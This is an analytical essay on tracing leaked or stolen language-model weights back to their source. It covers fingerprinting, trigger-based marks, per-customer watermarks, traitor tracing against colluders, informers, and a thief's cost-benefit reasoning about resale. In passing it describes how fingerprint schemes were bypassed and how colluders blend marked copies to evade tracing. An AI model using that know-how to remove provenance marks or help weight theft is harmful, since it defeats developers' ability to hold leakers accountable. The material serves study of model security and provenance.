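Even an organisation that wants to keep a model secret depends on its staff. An employee of a Mistral customer published the Miqu model, although the customer gained nothing obvious from the leak. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to about 40 companies in April 2026, and a security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. The outsiders who got in could only use the model, but the risk of a weights file leaking also grows with the number of people who have access to it. If each person has a 0.5%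 chance of leaking the file within a year, the risk is about 10% with 20 people and more than 99% with 1,000. A contractor that wants to sell a second copy at a good price should therefore prefer a small, secretive first buyer, even one that pays somewhat less.

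## Experiments on tracing a leaked model to its source

A small, secretive buyer also makes the contractor harder to catch. Before the patron can punish anyone, it has to notice that the model has got out and then settle three questions about the leaked file:

1. Whose model is it?
2. Which copy did it come from?
3. Who passed that copy on?

Suppose a model appears on a hosting site and its developer proves that it is the one hackers stole. The developer can use that proof in court, but it is much less useful to the patron, who still doesn't know whether to blame the contractor. Even if the patron can trace the file to the contractor's copy, the contractor's owner and five employees may all have had access. Since q is the chance that the patron notices the sale and blames the right person, it depends on whether the patron can identify who passed the file on.

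Companies that license their weights to customers have the same difficulty. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, point out that a company can prove a leaked model is its own without knowing which customer leaked it.

### Natural fingerprints

Comparing files byte for byte can identify an unmodified copy of a model, but it fails if someone has trained the copy further, compressed it or merged it with another model, as people often do. A natural fingerprint is a feature that survives such changes and that nobody had to plant. It exists because training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with different weights even if they share a design.

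*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests for whether two models were trained from the same random starting weights. The tests identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairings of 21 open-weight models. They still worked when one of the two models had been given a lot of additional training.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compare how two models process text rather than comparing their weights directly. They feed both models the same 200 short texts, measure how strongly each layer changes the model's internal representation of each text, and score how closely the two patterns agree. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a match. In a test of 14 source models against 56 candidates from seven families, the method correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated ones.

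The match also survived heavy modification:

| Change to the model | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Further training on 700 billion tokens | Above 0.99 |
| Quantization, in three models | 0.83 to 0.92 |
| Merging with two other models | 0.80 to 0.81 |

The absence of false alarms in 672 pairs is weaker evidence than it sounds, because models from one family resemble each other and seven families make only 21 different combinations. A method that wrongly matched one combination in ten would still have about an 11% chance of making no errors across all 21.

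Other methods did far worse in the same comparison. Three of them wrongly matched 71%, 98% and 100% of the unrelated pairs. These three measure how similar two models' internal representations are, and separately trained models often come to represent text in similar ways. A patron that relied on one of them might wrongly conclude that almost any open-weight model it tested came from its stolen model.

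The patron can compute a natural fingerprint from its own stolen copy without the developer's help, but it also needs the leaked file, or at least access to the suspect model's internal calculations. The models in the main comparison had at most about 14 billion parameters, so results might differ for a frontier model. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that methods based on comparing weights can require a lot of computation for very large models and usually work poorly after merging or distillation. These methods might therefore find no trace of the stolen model if an AI firm only used it to train its own.

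### Recognising a model from its answers

If a suspicious model is available only as an online service, an investigator can ask it questions but can't inspect its weights. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a way to identify such a model. Language models memorize text from late in their training slightly better than earlier text. The developer knows the order in which its model saw the examples, so it can check whether the suspect model predicts the later ones better. An unrelated model should show no such pattern, because the developer shuffled the examples at random.

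The shuffling also lets the developer calculate exactly how likely a false alarm is. That probability was at most one in 100 million for all but six of the more than 40 modified versions of open models tested, and three of those six had lost much of their quality. The test also suggested that a model researchers often use was trained on a different version of its dataset from the one in its documentation.

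Kuditipudi and colleagues can sometimes identify a model from its text without querying it. In their more sensitive method, the developer repeats the last part of the training several times with the examples in a different order, then checks which version best predicts the suspicious text. A few hundred tokens of text can be enough. Another method takes less computation because it skips the retraining, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens.

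These tests help the developer much more than the patron, because the patron probably has the weights but not the order of the training examples. If the model is already on public sale, text from it isn't evidence of a theft, since anyone with an account could have produced it, but even a few paragraphs from an unreleased model would be far more alarming.

Developers can make their model easier to recognize by training it to give a particular answer to a secret question, called a trigger. They then put that question to any service they suspect. Banerjee's secret phrase is the simplest version of this method. The operator of the suspicious service also sees the question, so the developer may be able to use each trigger only once.

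Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, tried to plant as many fingerprints as possible in a model. Each fingerprint pairs an ordinary-looking question with a sensible but uncommon answer. The researchers fitted 24,576 fingerprints into a model with 8 billion parameters without a significant loss of quality. When they planted 8,192 and then trained the model on other data, more than 60% survived.

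How many correct answers would prove a match? The team chose each answer at random from three candidates, so an unrelated model should give the expected one at most a third of the time. The chance of a false alarm is then at most

exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/3)²)

where M is the number of triggers tested and m is the number of correct answers the developer requires. If it tests 100 and requires more than 60, the chance is below one in a million.

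A service that doesn't give the expected answers to a fingerprint test could still be running the developer's model. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, completely bypassed ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful to ordinary customers. A developer that does get the expected answers can still be fairly sure it has found its model.

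A correct answer doesn't prove that anyone stole the weights either, since the service might be secretly passing its customers' questions to the developer. The developer could rule this out by checking whether its test question reached its servers.

### Marks that differ from copy to copy

The triggers and fingerprints described so far are the same in every copy of a model. To find out which copy leaked, the owner has to mark each copy differently before handing it over.

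Liu and colleagues built a system that does this for models that, like Kimi K3, use only a few of their experts for each token. In a marked copy, a secret phrase makes the model choose particular experts, and those choices form a code that identifies the customer who received the copy. The standard code has 16 positions with four possible symbols each, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations. The owner trains a set of components once, then combines them differently for each customer without any more training.

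The team made 50 marked copies of each of five models and read every code correctly. They identified the right customer every time among up to 10,000 customers. When they could see only a model's written answers, they recovered 234 of 240 codes in full, with no false matches in the unmarked originals.

At least 98% of the code positions remained readable after ordinary further training. The team could also read the marks directly from the weights after quantization to 3 bits per parameter. Some forms of pruning, which deletes parts of a model, damaged the signal in the model's choices but not the signal in its weights. The marked models kept about 97% of the originals' accuracy on four tests, so the marking may slightly reduce quality.

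The results may not hold for a stolen frontier model, for two reasons. The largest model in the experiment had about 30 billion parameters, roughly a ninetieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The method also depends on the unmarked original staying secret, and a contractor that breaks into the developer's network may steal that original.

In their paper on compressing stolen weights, Brown and colleagues tested a mark for tracing a leaked copy. The developer writes a 128-bit note into the copy on each server to identify when and where a thief took it. Marking one layer took a tenth of a second on a data centre chip. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the stored bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole note.

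That test is mild compared with Tang and colleagues' experiment, in which models were trained on up to 700 billion further tokens. Brown and colleagues marked only one layer and didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. They also reported no results on false matches or on whether the mark survives compression. The second omission is odd, because they expect thieves to compress stolen models.

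### Traitor tracing and colluding recipients

Marking each recipient's copy is a much older idea than language models. Chor, Fiat and Naor (1994), in *Tracing Traitors*, wanted to trace leaks of data that many people may legitimately receive. The classic example is pay television, where each subscriber's decoder can be given a different set of secret keys, so that the keys in a pirate decoder point to whoever supplied them. If all decoders contained the same keys, the leak could have come from any subscriber.

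Several subscribers can combine their keys to build a decoder that matches none of their own. Cryptographers therefore ask how many colluders a scheme can withstand. A scheme that resists three colluders must identify at least one of them whenever up to three subscribers combine their keys. It should also almost never accuse an innocent subscriber, so it can't simply accuse everyone whose keys look similar.

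People with differently marked copies of a model can collude in the same way. The copies differ only where the marks are, so comparing them reveals the marks. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) calls this a widespread weakness in current methods for image generators. Colluders can easily blend their copies into a new model whose fingerprint doesn't reliably match any of theirs. *BlackCATT* (2026), which studies models that several organisations train together, also found that giving each participant a different mark is not enough.

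One defence against colluders who compare their copies is to put the same trigger in many copies. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put each trigger in about a quarter of the copies, chosen at random. Some triggers are then in every colluder's copy, so comparing those copies doesn't reveal them. With 2,048 copies and three colluders, they identified at least one colluder almost every time if they used more than 2,048 triggers in total, or about 500 per copy.

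Larger groups of colluders are much harder to defeat. In the paper's worst-case formula, the number of triggers needed grows in proportion to 2ᴷ × Kᴷ⁺¹ for K colluders. Going from two colluders to three multiplies that number by about 20, and going from three to five multiplies it by more than 700. The team expects large groups to be rare because each colluder's copy has to run for every question. That wouldn't discourage colluders who blend their copies into a single model, which takes no more computing power to run than one copy.

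Liu and colleagues tested blended copies. With 10,000 customers, the standard code could handle five colluders, and the best code tested could handle 20. They also report identifying at least one of up to 100 colluders, but that test had only 100 customers, all colluding, so any name would have been correct. The system accused nobody if the evidence was ambiguous.

### When every copy is identical

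If a contractor gives its patron an exact copy of the stolen weights, comparing files can't show who leaked them later. The leaked file would match the contractor's copy, the patron's copy, the developer's original and any copy that another thief took. Even a perfect fingerprint would only confirm whose model it is, not which copy was leaked.

Suppose the patron initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the contractor leaked the file. It puts the chances for its own staff, an insider at the developer and an unrelated thief at 20% each. The table shows how marks could change these figures, assuming the marks are always readable and nobody has removed them.

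| What the leaked file shows | Contractor | Patron's staff | Developer's insider | Another thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks anywhere | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The developer's mark matches the time and place of the contractor's theft | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| The patron marked its own copies, and this one has no such mark | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The patron can't read the developer's mark without the developer's secret codes. But a developer that wants to embarrass the thieves might announce where and when it lost the file, and the patron could check that against its contractor's reports.

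The patron controls the other mark and can put it in every copy it gives to its own offices. It can't mark the copy the contractor kept, because the contractor had the file first. If a marked file leaks, the patron knows which office to investigate, and if the leaked file is unmarked, the patron's own staff are probably innocent. A contractor that knows about this system would have more reason to fear a leak of its own copy.

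Marks can fail, however, and the contractor may be blamed for someone else's leak. If a leaker in one of the patron's offices had a 10% chance of losing the mark by modifying the file, the contractor's share in the third row would fall only from 50% to 49%. That hardly matters for one investigation, but it matters more if the patron punishes whoever looks most likely to be the source. The patron would then punish the contractor in every row of the table, including the first, where it would be wrong 60% of the time. These mistakes would weaken its threat against sellers.

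A patron could avoid much of this by limiting who handles the file. It could make the contractor work on government computers, or have the stolen data sent straight to a government server and mark it there before anyone else receives a copy. But the patron would lose some of the distance that made a contractor attractive, because if the break-in goes wrong, investigators might trace it to the government's own machines.

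Even perfect marking wouldn't show which person at the firm was responsible. If the patron has a 25% chance of tracing a leak to the firm and then picks one of five employees at random, the guilty employee's q is 5%. The owner's q could be 25%, because the patron can punish the whole firm without finding the culprit. Employees may therefore have a lower q than the owner, as well as a smaller L.

### Informers, undercover buyers and payments

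A patron can learn things from people that it can't learn from any file. Mistral had marked the leaked Miqu model, and Meta had probably given each LLaMA recipient a separate download link, but neither company publicly named a leaker. The FBI used payment receipts and contracts to catch Peter Williams, after his employer had wrongly suspected one of his colleagues.

Anyone who knows about a sale could tell the patron. If each person has a 3% chance of doing so within a year, the risk is about 6% when two people know and 22% when eight do. A contractor needs at least one buyer, and may also need an employee to run a demonstration, a broker to find the customer and someone to move the money.

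Rewards can make informing more attractive. The United States offered up to $10 million for information about people connected with i-Soon, the Chinese hacking contractor. They included eight employees, among them the chief executive and the sales director, and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Indicts China’s iSoon ‘Hackers-for-Hire’ Operatives*.

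An employee in China would take a serious risk by claiming such a reward. Suppose the employee expects a 20% chance of receiving $1 million, and would lose $10 million if the Chinese government found out. Informing pays on average only if the chance of discovery is below about 2%. Even if the employee informs, American officials might not tell the patron about the sale. They could reveal it in an indictment, but they could also use it to pressure the contractor into working for them.

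A reward from the patron would be safer to claim, and could be much smaller. If five people at the firm split the proceeds of a $1 million sale equally, each gets $200,000. If the patron pays $300,000 for proof of the sale, each of them would make more by reporting it than by taking part. The patron would have to require evidence such as a payment record, because rival contractors and unhappy employees would have a reason to make false accusations.

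The patron could also find out who is selling without a fingerprint, by sending an undercover buyer. If one in ten prospective buyers secretly works for the patron, a contractor that approaches five of them has a 41% chance of approaching at least one who does. Selling to long-standing customers is safer, which again favours contractors that already sell other stolen goods.

Payments also leave evidence, and larger ones are harder to explain. A contractor that takes in $2 million a year could probably hide $25,000 among its ordinary income, but $20 million would be conspicuous if the patron looked at its accounts. So q may rise with the sale price, which would make the highest offers somewhat less attractive than they appear.

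A contractor could put a different code in each customer's copy of the model to find out which customer resells it. But it couldn't do much to punish that customer, and keeping the list of codes would be dangerous. If the patron found the list, it could trace every marked copy in circulation back to the contractor.

### One quiet sale and many sales

Whether the patron notices depends largely on what the buyer does with the model. If a foreign agency runs it secretly on its own computers, the developer can't use any of these technical methods. If the buyer opens a public service, the developer can test it, and Banerjee notes that exposure would hurt a state diplomatically if it had stolen the model. The patron would then have a strong reason to find whoever sold the copy, but the test wouldn't identify the seller.

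The estimates below are guesses, because nobody has published detection rates for secret sales. They assume that each quiet buyer has a 5% chance of alerting the patron and each criminal buyer a 10% chance. They also assume that the patron is more likely to identify a contractor that has left ten sets of messages and payments than one with a single set.

| Sales | Chance the patron notices | Chance it then blames the right contractor | q |
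|---|---|---|---|
| One, to an agency that uses the model in secret | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| One, to a buyer that opens a public service | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Ten, to buyers that use the model in secret | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Ten, to criminals | 65% | 50% | 33% |

If L is $10 million, the single quiet sale would be worth making under the break-even rule at any price above about $150,000, but selling to the ten criminals would be worth it only if they paid nearly $5 million in total. That is almost $500,000 each, about five times the most that a criminal group seems likely to pay for a model already on public sale.

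More sales can make the seller harder to identify. If 50 people have the same unmarked file, the patron has 50 possible sources for the next leak and may not be able to single out a contractor that sold one copy early on. But the contractor would have to avoid being identified during the first few sales, when there are few other suspects and any buyer could still name it to the patron.
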